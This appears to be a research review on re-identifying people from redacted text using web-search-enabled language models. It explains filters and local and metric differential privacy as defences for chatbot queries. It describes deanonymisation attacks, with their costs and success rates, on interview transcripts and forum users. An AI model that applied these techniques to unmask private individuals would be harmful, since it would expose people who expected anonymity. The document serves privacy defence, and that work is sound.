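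In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. A model with web search linked six of the 24 to particular publications, and each took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. A publication with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to that group, but some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author.

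Li checked the matches by hand and reported them to Anthropic within a day of the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That may settle whether participants consented, but the result is just as relevant to filters, because a cheap search recovered some of the identifying details that had been removed. Li expects more matches as papers still under review are published.

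Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities could be checked because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The team summarised each person's posts and removed names, user handles and web links. A model with web search then named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The team also tested 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged by hand that the model had named nine people correctly and two wrongly.

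The 67% figure greatly overstates how often people who are trying to stay anonymous would be identified. The people tested had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were not trying to hide who they were, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most. The model also had a summary of everything each person had posted, whereas a typical query is a paragraph or two.

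Forum posts are a closer comparison for all the queries from one account than for a single query. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users who discuss films into two profiles each, then tried to match the profiles using only the films mentioned and the opinions about them. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, the attack matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common. A filter that examines each query separately would pass every one of these opinions because each is harmless by itself, but the provider could still collect ten of them from the same account.

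Being one of many candidates gives a person only limited extra protection. In a test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, with 90% of matches correct, the attacker found 68% of people among 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% among 89,000. When the attacker was set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45% of people, compared with 0.1% for a method that researchers had earlier used on Netflix ratings. The older method needs a table of fixed attributes, while a language model can work from ordinary sentences like those in a provider's logs.

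### Testing filters against web search

Real interviews come with no list of correct identities, so nobody can tell how many matches a method missed or got wrong. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) had no such list when they searched for the subjects of all 1,250 Anthropic interviews. Their first pass named a person with high confidence in 61 cases. They repeated the searches and kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repetition removes one-off guesses, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. The procedure will also have missed people whom a stronger model could find, so the true number of identifiable people could be higher or lower than 43.

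They then built a test with known answers from 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and work, and had linked to a web page about themselves. For each person, a language model invented an interview about using AI at work, using facts from the page but only hinting at direct identifiers. The researchers reviewed transcripts that two other models had flagged, and removed all personal names. Thirty human judges who saw a mix of these and real Anthropic interviews told them apart 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

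Wen and Li told nine models, in 15 configurations, to name the person in each transcript. They blocked search results from r/IAmA itself. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the transcripts. These configurations included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, so an AI company couldn't prevent the attack by making its own models refuse such requests.

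Search improved the results of all four models that were tested with and without it. Without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named between 15% and 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training, while GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. With search, the main difficulty was finding a page that mentioned the right person. When search found such a page, the models gave the correct name 91% of the time.

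The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. Of all the names that the six strongest search configurations proposed, 18% to 45% were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high confidence. Someone who stole a large set of queries could therefore discard most of the output and keep a short list of names that are nearly all correct.

Professors were the easiest to identify, with 51% on average named correctly at high confidence, and actors were the hardest, at 6%. Wen and Li think this is because a professor's institution, subject and publications are indexed online and together match only one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. A small-town vet whose practice has a website is probably more like the professor than the actor.

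Everyone in this test had a public presence, and Wen and Li warn against reading the results as an estimate for the population. The 3.4% from the real interviews helps balance these results, but it isn't directly comparable because it comes mainly from one smaller model and a strict rule for accepting a name. Most people who send queries have less written about them online than the 822 do, but they also tell a chatbot things they wouldn't say in an interview about work.

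The researchers tested defences on 143 transcripts that at least one of 12 configurations had already solved, which is why the average success rate in this sample, 75.1%, is much higher than in the full set. They edited the transcripts in several ways and ran the 12 configurations again.

| Edit | Characters changed | Average success | Kimi K3's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edit | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
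| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Paraphrasing the phrases a trained 7B model marks | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Deleting the phrases a trained 7B model marks | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Swapping identifying facts for false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

After Presidio's masking, at least one configuration still named the subject in 122 of the 143 transcripts (85.3%). The comparison puts Presidio at a slight disadvantage because the researchers had already removed personal names, which it detects best. But this section is about queries whose names have already been removed. Ordinary wording, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time, usually identified people in these transcripts, and Presidio has no category for it.

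False facts gave the lowest average and defeated every configuration on 44 transcripts, but they are a poor choice for a gatekeeper. Wen and Li's method started from a complete list of facts about each person, and false facts in a query can produce a false answer, as with the licensing question whose state changed from Vermont to Ohio. Some attackers also noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person. An attacker that believes the false facts may accuse someone unconnected to the text.

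### Finding the phrases that identify someone

Qwen-2.5-7B, the open-weight model in the table with about seven billion parameters, is more promising for use on a device. Wen and Li had GPT-5.4-mini use the attackers' searches and, where available, their reasoning to mark the phrases that had led to each person. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B to mark such phrases without seeing any attack. Before training, it marked 8.2% of the text, and only 20% of what it marked overlapped with GPT-5.4-mini's choices. After training, it marked 2.7% of the text, and the overlap was 77%.

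The model still found only about half of the text that GPT-5.4-mini had marked. Deleting what it chose also removed six times as much text as Presidio did, so part of its advantage comes from cutting more. All the training transcripts were interviews built around the same eight questions, and Wen and Li haven't tested the model on other kinds of text. A medical query has a different structure, and the model might correctly treat "isoniazid" as a distinctive detail and delete it, even though the answer depends on that word most.

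Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tried to keep more of the useful content. (Tianshi Li, who ran the first study of the scientists' interviews, co-wrote both this paper and AgentDoxx.) Their system, AURA, decides what to hide and what to replace it with in separate steps. It begins with eight standard attributes, such as age, location and occupation, and has a model with web search add any others that could identify this particular person. It then runs Staab and colleagues' rewriting loop, but only to see which phrases the loop changes. AURA masks those phrases in the original text, writes several sets of replacements, and scores each set for what an attacker could infer and how much useful content it loses. It picks the set with the best privacy score and uses the usefulness score only to break ties.

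The team tested AURA on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews. An earlier attack had traced each of these to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees again. To measure what information remained, the team checked whether a judge model could still recover facts about each interviewee together with what that person had said.

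| Filter | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' iterative anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes only | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, with attributes added by web search | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

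The ranges cover the three attackers and, for AURA, three rewriting models. The iterative anonymiser did much worse here than its 2% in RAT-Bench, as one would expect when the attackers can search the web and differ from the model inside the filter. Uzor and colleagues chose a single rewrite for their gatekeepers. In this test, the detailed instruction, which also told the model what to preserve, left about twice as many people identifiable as the short one.

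AURA gets its best results by having a cloud model with web search read the unfiltered text to find extra attributes, which a gatekeeper can't do. Even a local model doing the same search would reveal the query's most distinctive details to the search engine. The version with eight standard attributes avoids this. With the open-weight models Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B doing the rewriting, it let through between 3 and 12 of the 53. Both models are large for a home computer. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the smaller one needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, more than twice the size of the larger model that Uzor and colleagues used.

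The information score also measures what a social scientist would want from an interview, so it is weak evidence of whether a chatbot could still answer a question. For example, a rewrite of Ruiz's query could keep three-quarters of its facts but lose the one about liver enzymes.

A provider can keep a filtered query and try again to identify its subject when better models arrive. After the phrases marked by the trained model were deleted from Wen and Li's 143 transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 11.2% of the subjects. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 50.3% at its highest reasoning setting. The newer model isn't a "mini" version, so the gap isn't all due to 15 months of progress, but testing the filter only against the older model would have underestimated the identification rate by a factor of more than four. Li and colleagues state that AURA offers no formal guarantee,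 and that resisting three current attackers does not establish protection against future ones.

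## What local differential privacy guarantees for one message

A failed attack on filtered text can mean that the text is safe or that the attacker was weak. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) calls such test results empirical evidence, as opposed to formal evidence, which is a mathematical guarantee that holds for any attacker. Local differential privacy (LDP) gives formal evidence. A gatekeeper that satisfies LDP adds randomness to what it sends, so whatever the provider receives could also have come from a different query.

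### Answering a question with two coins

The basic method of local differential privacy predates the theory. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 as randomised response, a way to survey people about things they might lie about. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which each person gives the true answer with probability 2/3 and the false answer with probability 1/3. The interviewer never learns whether a particular person's answer was true.

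Another version uses two coin tosses. Suppose a survey asks Ruiz, "Do you take isoniazid?" Ruiz tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, Ruiz answers truthfully. If it lands tails, Ruiz tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who takes the drug says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who doesn't says yes with probability 1/4. A yes is therefore three times as likely from someone who takes isoniazid as from someone who doesn't, but Ruiz can always claim that the second toss produced it.

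LDP makes this factor of three into a general rule. A randomised program M satisfies LDP with privacy budget ε if, for every pair of possible inputs x and x′ and every possible output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

where e is about 2.718. In the two-coin survey the factor is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, as Cyffers (2025) notes in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*. Telling the truth two times in three gives a factor of 2 and an ε of about 0.7. More generally, a yes-or-no answer can be true with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. At ε = 0 the answer is a plain coin toss and carries no information.

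*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to text before it goes to an untrusted cloud model. The input x is what the user typed, and y is what the gatekeeper sends.

The words "every pair" make the rule very strict. Differential privacy was first developed for databases, where a trusted party holds everyone's records and adds noise to the published results, and it compared only databases that differ in one person's data. LDP has no trusted party and compares any two inputs, as Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*. If the input is the whole query, Ruiz's question and a request for a lasagne recipe must each be able to produce the same outputs, with probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^ε. Presidio can't meet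 this condition for any ε, because its version of Ruiz's query still contains "isoniazid" and a lasagne query could never produce that text.

### How far an observer's belief can move

The rule also limits what an observer can come to believe. Take any secret that the query might give away, such as the fact that the user takes a tuberculosis drug. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds on the secret after seeing y are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much likelier y is if the secret is true than if it is false. Many different queries are compatible with the secret and many others are not, but LDP limits the ratio for every pair of them, so it also limits the ratio between the two averages. Hence

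odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

and, by the same argument, the odds can't fall by more than that factor either.

Suppose the provider initially believes there is a 1% chance that the user has some condition, which is odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to 2.72 to 99, or a 2.7% chance. At ε = 4, the odds can rise by a factor of about 55, to a 36% chance. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the chance can reach 99.6%. The factor is e^ε, so raising ε from 1 to 10 weakens the guarantee by much more than ten times. Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, derive the same limit directly as a probability.

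Simple methods can reach these upper bounds. In the two-coin survey, if someone has a 1% chance of taking isoniazid, a yes raises the odds to exactly 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%.

Local differential privacy limits how much one message can change the provider's belief, but the final belief can still be high. At ε = 1, a provider that already thinks a secret is 50% likely to be true can become up to 73% confident. If Ruiz asked about isoniazid last week without a gatekeeper, the provider already knows about the drug, and adding noise to today's message can't undo that.

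### Side knowledge and better software

Sweeney could find Governor Weld's medical records because a voter list supplied the missing name. Filters are vulnerable to this kind of attack because nobody can foresee which other lists exist. LDP accounts for it by treating everything else the attacker knows as part of their prior belief. Laud and Pankova do this explicitly by conditioning the attacker's guess on the extra knowledge, both before and after the output arrives. A thief who has a list of Vermont vets and knows Ruiz's age may start with better odds, but the noisy query still multiplies those odds by at most e^ε because its randomness is independent of the list.

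The attacker may also know the program and the value of ε. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) assume this in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*. Only the random numbers have to stay secret, just as Ruiz must hide the coins.

The guarantee covers only what the program sends. The provider still sees the account name, the network address and the time of day. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, also warns that a program's running time can reveal something about the data, and that rounding errors in computer arithmetic can make the noise less protective. It advises developers to use well-tested software libraries for this reason.

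The guarantee also doesn't weaken over time. Anything computed from the noisy query alone satisfies LDP with the same ε, a property called post-processing. This holds because a computation can only merge or relabel outputs, and if each output's probability stays within a factor of e^ε, so does any sum of them. A provider could keep the noisy query for ten years and run a far better model on it, and the same limit would still apply. Filters have no such protection. Wen and Li found that a newer model identified many more people from the same edited transcripts than an older one had.

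Batan Arachchige and colleagues ask the cloud model to repair the noisy text before answering it. They rely on the post-processing theorem, which guarantees that the repair can't reveal more than the privacy budget allows. The theorem also applies to a model that is trying to help, so if an attacker can't work out what Ruiz asked, the model can't either.

### Twenty turns of conversation

If a gatekeeper sends two outputs about the same data, each with fresh noise, the two ratios multiply. The product of e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ is e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the budgets add, a rule called composition. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses of one dataset at ε = 0.1 each use a total budget of 1. Cyffers points out that k-anonymity has no comparable rule, and that applying it twice to the same data can expose a person who was hidden in each table alone.

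Composition also holds when a malicious provider adapts its questions. The provider might ask Ruiz about alcohol, then jaundice, then the clinic, choosing each question after seeing the last noisy reply. The definition by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues allows for this by letting each new randomiser depend on all the earlier outputs. Choosing the question gives the provider no extra information, because it chooses using only outputs it already has. Whatever the question, Ruiz's next reply multiplies the odds by at most that reply's own e^ε. The total ε is still the sum of the replies' ε values, provided that the gatekeeper keeps count and stops sending anything that depends on the user's data when the budget runs out.

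In an ordinary chat, twenty turns at ε = 1 add up to a total ε of 20. This allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 485 million, so a belief of 1% could become near certainty.

The typical case is not much better than this worst case if every turn depends on the same fact. Suppose each of the 20 turns contains a fresh noisy answer to the same yes-or-no question. At ε = 1, each answer has a 73% chance of being true, so about 15 of the 20 will be true. The five false answers cancel five of the true ones, and the remaining ten multiply the odds by e^10, which raises the provider's belief from 1% to 99.6%.

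To keep the total ε at 1, the gatekeeper would have to limit each turn to ε = 0.05. A yes-or-no answer would then be true 51.2% of the time, only slightly better than random guessing.

Sending the same noisy text again uses no more of the privacy budget, because copying is post-processing. If a chatbot needs the earlier conversation with each new turn, the gatekeeper can therefore resend the old noisy version without using more budget. A fact that affects only two turns uses only the budgets of those two, but in a conversation about Ruiz's liver, most turns would depend on the same illness. Looser variants of differential privacy give a smaller total budget over long sequences, but Near and Darais see no significant gain from them when there are only a few releases.

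### What counts as a small budget

NIST's final guidelines (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are the usual official reference for choosing ε. In the draft, Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that values at the upper end don't always give meaningful protection. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness.

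Specialists also disagree about which values of epsilon are acceptable. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) gave common values from 0.001 to 20. Five considered 4 or less common or ideal, two found values up to 10 reasonable in flexible applications, and one called anything above 10 "basically no privacy". *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists 2.64 for Google's daily mobility reports during the pandemic and 17.14 for the US Census Bureau's 2020 file on persons. It warns that large values let an organisation claim to use differential privacy without providing the protection.

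The census figure is a poor precedent for a gatekeeper. The Census Bureau adds noise to totals that cover many people, so an attacker would usually need to know nearly everyone else's data to get close to the theoretical limit. A cloud provider sees one person's noisy data, so it can reach the limit without knowing anything else, as the two-coin survey shows.

Pathiraja and Reiter suggest that the data holder first decide how large an increase in an adversary's odds it would accept at each level of prior suspicion. Each limit implies a maximum ε, and the data holder uses the smallest. They designed the method for published statistics, but the conversion is simpler under LDP. Suppose Ruiz could accept the provider's belief in a liver problem rising from 1% to 10%. The odds would rise from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11, so ε can be at most the natural logarithm of 11, or about 2.4. Ruiz can choose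 this limit without knowing what an ε of 2.4 means. It is harder to determine whether the cloud model can do anything useful with a query protected at such a small ε.

### Why the cloud can't tell what the user asked

Suppose a user might send any one of M queries, and the cloud considers them all equally likely. Before anything arrives, its odds on the real query are 1 to M − 1. LDP lets these rise to at most e^ε to M − 1. The chance that the cloud correctly picks out the query is therefore at most

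e^ε / (e^ε + M − 1)

With 1,000 possible queries and ε = 1, the chance is 0.27%. Raising it to 50% requires e^ε = 999, or an ε of about 6.9.

Randomised response with M options already reaches the upper bound in the formula, so no other kind of noise would do better. The gatekeeper sends the real query with exactly that probability and otherwise sends one of the others at random. At ε = 1, the user would nearly always get an answer to a different query.

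| ε | Highest belief in a secret that started at 1% | Highest chance of picking the right query out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2.4 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 36% | 5.2% |
| 6.9 | 91% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 96% |

At Ruiz's limit of 2.4, the cloud has about a 1% chance of having the right question. When that chance reaches 50%, the guarantee allows a suspicion to grow from 1% to 91%. The two columns rise together because the model and the provider receive the same text.

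People can also ask more than a thousand different things. If a health question can name one of 1,000 drugs, one of ten test results and one of ten decisions, there are 100,000 combinations, and an even chance requires an ε of 11.5. Every tenfold increase in the number of possible queries adds another 2.3 to the required ε.

Cyffers makes a similar calculation but is less worried by large values of ε. With 3,790 emoji to choose from, a user with the same privacy budget as in the two-coin survey would send the wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. Sending the right one 75% of the time, as the survey does with its yes or no, requires an ε of about 9.3. Cyffers argues that this value is less bad than it looks, because the user can still plausibly deny having chosen that emoji.

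This is fair if every emoji is equally likely beforehand. For a popular one with a prior of 1%, the same output would raise the provider's belief to 99%, leaving little deniability. Some queries are also more likely than others. The cloud can identify a common query at a smaller budget, entirely because of what it could already guess. For example, a query with a prior of 10% reaches an even chance at ε = 2.2.

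A strong guarantee over the whole query prevents the cloud from knowing what the user asked. This follows from the definition, so a better language model won't change it. However, it depends on the assumption that the cloud has to identify the query to be useful.

### When the cloud doesn't need to know

The assumption fails for any detail that doesn't affect the answer. A gatekeeper that always replaces the user's name with the same placeholder sends the same text for every possible name, so it satisfies LDP with ε = 0 for the name, and the answer is just as good. Laud and Pankova define this sort of guarantee for one component of the data by comparing only inputs that differ in that component. The gatekeeper could also replace Ruiz's job and town with placeholders.

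The guarantee covers a name only if the gatekeeper finds it, so if the gatekeeper misses "olivia" in lower case, that name is unprotected. Even when the name has a perfect guarantee, the provider may be able to look it up from the details left in the message. Laud and Pankova require attributes to be independent when they combine them, and a name is hardly independent of "the only vet in a town of 4,000".

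A user can also ask for several answers and choose among them on the device. Ruiz could ask at what enzyme levels a patient should stop taking isoniazid, with and without symptoms, instead of saying that the enzymes have tripled. The reply would list the thresholds, and Ruiz could compare them with the test result at home. This hides the result completely, with ε = 0, if the gatekeeper would have sent the same question for any result. If it asks about thresholds only when the enzymes are high, the question reveals that they are high.

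The same method could hide the drug if the gatekeeper requested the thresholds for a fixed list of fifty drugs that can harm the liver. The reply would be longer, and the device would have to do more processing.

It is possible to calculate that price in general. If the gatekeeper sends k of the M possible queries at once, the chance that the real one is among them is at most

k e^ε / (k e^ε + M − k)

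For an even chance that the real query is among those sent, a client with 1,000 possible queries has to send 269 of them at ε = 1, or 18 at ε = 4. Sending all 1,000 reveals nothing about which one is real. Getting 18 short answers is practical, and for a small enough list of questions this may be the best use of LDP. But somebody has to write the list in advance, and few people's real questions would be on it. With a list of 100,000, the client would have to send about 1,800 queries at ε = 4.

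Finally, a rough version of the query may be enough. M counts only questions that need different answers, not different wordings of the same question. If Ruiz would accept a general leaflet and there are only ten, the cloud has a 50% chance of picking the right one at ε = 2.2 and a 90% chance at ε = 4.4. Metric differential privacy extends this idea by weakening the guarantee. The allowed factor grows with the distance between two queries, so the provider may learn the general topic but has trouble telling similar queries apart.

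However, a general leaflet wouldn't be enough to decide whether to take tomorrow's pill. The limit applies in full when the user wants one specific answer, that answer depends on the sensitive detail, and there are too many alternatives to ask about them all. Many of the queries people most want to keep private meet these conditions, such as a description of a marriage or a draft of a resignation letter.

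### Why the noise averages out over millions of people

Google and Apple have both used LDP to collect statistics from their users. Suppose a million people take part in the two-coin survey about isoniazid and 1% of them take it. About 7,500 of the 10,000 who take the drug say yes, and so do about 247,500 of the 990,000 who don't. The analyst sees 255,000 yes answers, a share of 25.5%. The second coin produces a yes in a quarter of all answers, and only half the people are told to answer truthfully, so the analyst subtracts 25% and doubles the rest, which gives 1%.

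The coin flips won't split exactly as expected, but over a million people the errors nearly cancel, so the estimate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. The analyst still learns almost nothing about any one person, since a yes raises the probability that the person takes isoniazid only from 1% to 2.9%.

With 100 people, the typical error is about nine percentage points, far too large to detect a drug that 1% of people take. With one person, the estimate is either 150% or −50%.

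Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that the number of people needed grows with 1/(ε²τ²), where ε is the privacy budget and τ is the error the analyst can accept. Halving either one therefore requires four times as many people. A trusted party that collects the true answers and adds noise once, to the total, needs far fewer people. Near and Darais report that Apple's emoji counts are useful only for the most popular emoji, even with a huge number of users, and that developers seldom use the local model for anything as complex as machine learning.

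A chatbot query comes from one sender who wants an answer about one case, so the errors cannot cancel out across many users. A gatekeeper could send many noisy copies of the query for the cloud model to average, but each copy with fresh noise uses more of the privacy budget. Twenty copies at ε = 1 use a budget of 20, and the provider can average them as easily as the model can.

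## Replacing words under metric differential privacy

If a user only wants to hide which drug a query names, a query about isoniazid doesn't need to look like a request for a lasagne recipe. Metric differential privacy is a weaker guarantee that allows the two to look different. Researchers have mostly applied it one word at a time. The gatekeeper replaces each word with a randomly chosen one, favouring words of similar meaning, and sends the result.

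### Distances between words

To do this, the gatekeeper needs a number for how different two words are, which it gets from word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that a model learns for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The numbers are the word's coordinates in a space where words with similar uses, such as the names of two tuberculosis drugs, usually lie close together.

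Metric differential privacy puts this distance into the definition. A randomised program M satisfies it if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = y]

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the inputs. Ordinary LDP is the special case in which any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart.

Suppose ε is 2 and, to use invented distances, isoniazid is 0.5 units from rifampicin, another tuberculosis drug, and 5 units from "lasagne". For the two drugs, the allowed factor is e^1, or about 2.7, so a provider that thought them equally likely can become at most 73% sure which one the user typed. For isoniazid and lasagne, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the provider can become 99.995% sure.

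Metric differential privacy first became popular for location data, where a phone reports a random point near its owner. The app gets the city but not the street, which is enough to recommend a restaurant. This works badly for Ruiz, who mainly wants to hide taking a tuberculosis drug at all. The method reveals that the query is about a tuberculosis drug and hides which one, even though the answer depends on the specific drug.

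### Adding noise and taking the nearest word

The best-known method comes from Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*. For each word, the program does the following:

1. It looks up the word's embedding.
2. It picks a random direction, and a random distance from a gamma distribution whose average is n/ε, where n is the number of dimensions.
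3. It moves that far from the word's point in that direction.
4. It finds the vocabulary word nearest to the new point and sends that instead.

With heavy noise, "hockey" became words such as "futsal" and "broomball". With light noise, it became "nhl" or stayed "hockey".

The average noise is n/ε, so the same ε means six times as much noise in 300 dimensions as in 50. Rescaling the embeddings would also change what ε means. Feyisetan and colleagues therefore do not claim the usual guarantees of differential privacy, and choose ε by experiment. They ran the program 1,000 times on each word and counted how often the word came back unchanged and how many different replacements appeared. With 50-dimensional embeddings and ε = 5, every word had at least 300 different replacements, and none came back unchanged more than 500 times.

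The method was designed for a company that collects one word from each of many users and passes the words to analysts. In tests, a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at the better settings. The noise reduced performance most on answering questions about insurance, the task most like using a chatbot.

Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, tried to reproduce the word counts and got completely different ones. When they followed the published steps exactly, the program returned the original word more than 99% of the time on average at ε = 25 and above. They could match the earlier results only by changing step 4 to an approximate search, which is faster but doesn't always find the nearest word.

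| Word, at ε = 19 | Unchanged with approximate search | Unchanged with exact search |
|---|---|---|
| encryption | 315 of 1,000 | 995 of 1,000 |
| hockey | 593 of 1,000 | 996 of 1,000 |
| spacecraft | 385 of 1,000 | 985 of 1,000 |

The 2019 paper doesn't mention approximate search. Carpentier and colleagues suspect that the experiments used it, because it appears in the code later published for the method by Amazon, whose employees wrote the paper.

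The exact search fails because the noise is spread over many dimensions. At ε = 19 and 300 dimensions, the noise averages about 16 units, but the typical movement towards any particular word is only 16/√300, or 0.9 units. For a word 5 units away to become the nearest, the noise has to move the point more than 2.5 units towards it, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The point usually ends up far from every word, with the original still the closest.

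Both versions satisfy the same mathematical guarantee, because the search uses only the noisy point, which makes it post-processing. At ε = 19, the guarantee allows the probabilities that two words 5 units apart produce the same output to differ by a factor of up to e^95, so a program can meet it and still send nearly every word as the user typed it.

To repair the method, Carpentier and colleagues add a step from a separate paper by the same team. The program ranks the whole vocabulary by distance from the word found in step 4, then draws the final word at random, favouring the top of the ranking. Under the rule as printed, each rank is e^ε times as likely as the next. With an ε of 19 or more, the draw would almost always return the top-ranked word, so the added step would change very little.

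### Drawing the replacement from a list

Later methods skip the noisy point and draw the replacement directly from a list of candidates. They use the exponential mechanism, a general recipe for making a random choice that favours good options. Each candidate y gets a score u(x, y) for how well it would replace the original word x, and the program picks it with probability proportional to

exp(ε × u(x, y) / 2Δu)

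where Δu is the most that any candidate's score can change when the input changes. The 2 is there because a different input can change the chosen word's weight by a factor of up to e^(ε/2) and the total of all the weights by another e^(ε/2). Together these make e^ε.

Suppose the list for "isoniazid" has four candidates and the score is minus the distance, scaled so that the greatest distance is 1. Δu is then 1. With invented distances, the chances of sending each word are:

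| Replacement | Distance | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isoniazid | 0 | 31% | 43% | 76% |
| rifampicin | 0.3 | 27% | 27% | 17% |
| ethambutol | 0.5 | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| paracetamol | 1 | 19% | 10% | 0.5% |

At ε = 1, the cloud model receives the wrong drug name more than two-thirds of the time. Ethambutol is a particularly bad substitute in Ruiz's question because it rarely harms the liver and its main risk is to eyesight. At ε = 10, the model usually receives the correct name, so the provider can usually see it too.

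The two best-known methods of this kind differ mainly in how many candidate replacements they allow for each word. *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) introduces SanText, which lets any word in the vocabulary replace any other and satisfies metric differential privacy. With so many candidates, the original word is unlikely to be kept. Given the scaled distances above and 65,713 candidates, the program would keep "isoniazid" at most 0.2% of the time even at ε = 10, because it is more likely to choose one of the thousands of poor candidates than the one good one.

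*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) introduces CusText, which avoids this by dividing the vocabulary into separate groups of 20 similar words. A word can only be replaced with another from its own group. Within a group, CusText satisfies the ordinary definition of differential privacy, with no distance in the exponent, but it does not hide which group the word is in. If a group consists of 20 tuberculosis drugs, the provider can tell from any of them that the user typed the name of a tuberculosis drug.

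Chen and colleagues also leave words outside their vocabulary unchanged, except for numbers. Carpentier and colleagues point out that these words are often rare names of people and places, which most need protection. A surname or the name of an unusual drug could therefore reach the cloud model unchanged.

Both teams tested their methods with a classifier that labelled short film reviews as positive or negative. The versions with a plus sign keep many common words, such as "the" and "of".

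| Method | Accuracy at metric ε = 3, Yue and colleagues | Accuracy at ordinary ε = 3, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| CusText+ | – | 76.8% |
| CusText | – | 70.3% |
| SanText+ | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| SanText | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| Feyisetan and colleagues' method | 53.5% | 50.3% |
| Random words | 49.9% | 50.1% |

SanText's accuracy drops from 84% to chance, probably mostly because the two teams count the privacy budget differently. Chen and colleagues convert a metric budget to an ordinary one by multiplying it by the greatest distance between any two words. If that distance is 10, a metric ε of 3 becomes an ordinary ε of 30. Their larger vocabulary would also lower SanText's accuracy.

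These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The classifiers were small by today's standards, and the researchers trained them on text with the same kind of noise, whereas someone querying a commercial chatbot can't retrain it. Sorting reviews into two classes is also relatively easy with noisy text, because many words in a review indicate the same class and a few of them are enough.

### InferDPT and its local model

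*InferDPT* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapted word replacement to text generation. The cloud's reply isn't expected to be usable on its own, so a small model on the user's device, which has the original text, uses the reply to write the final output.

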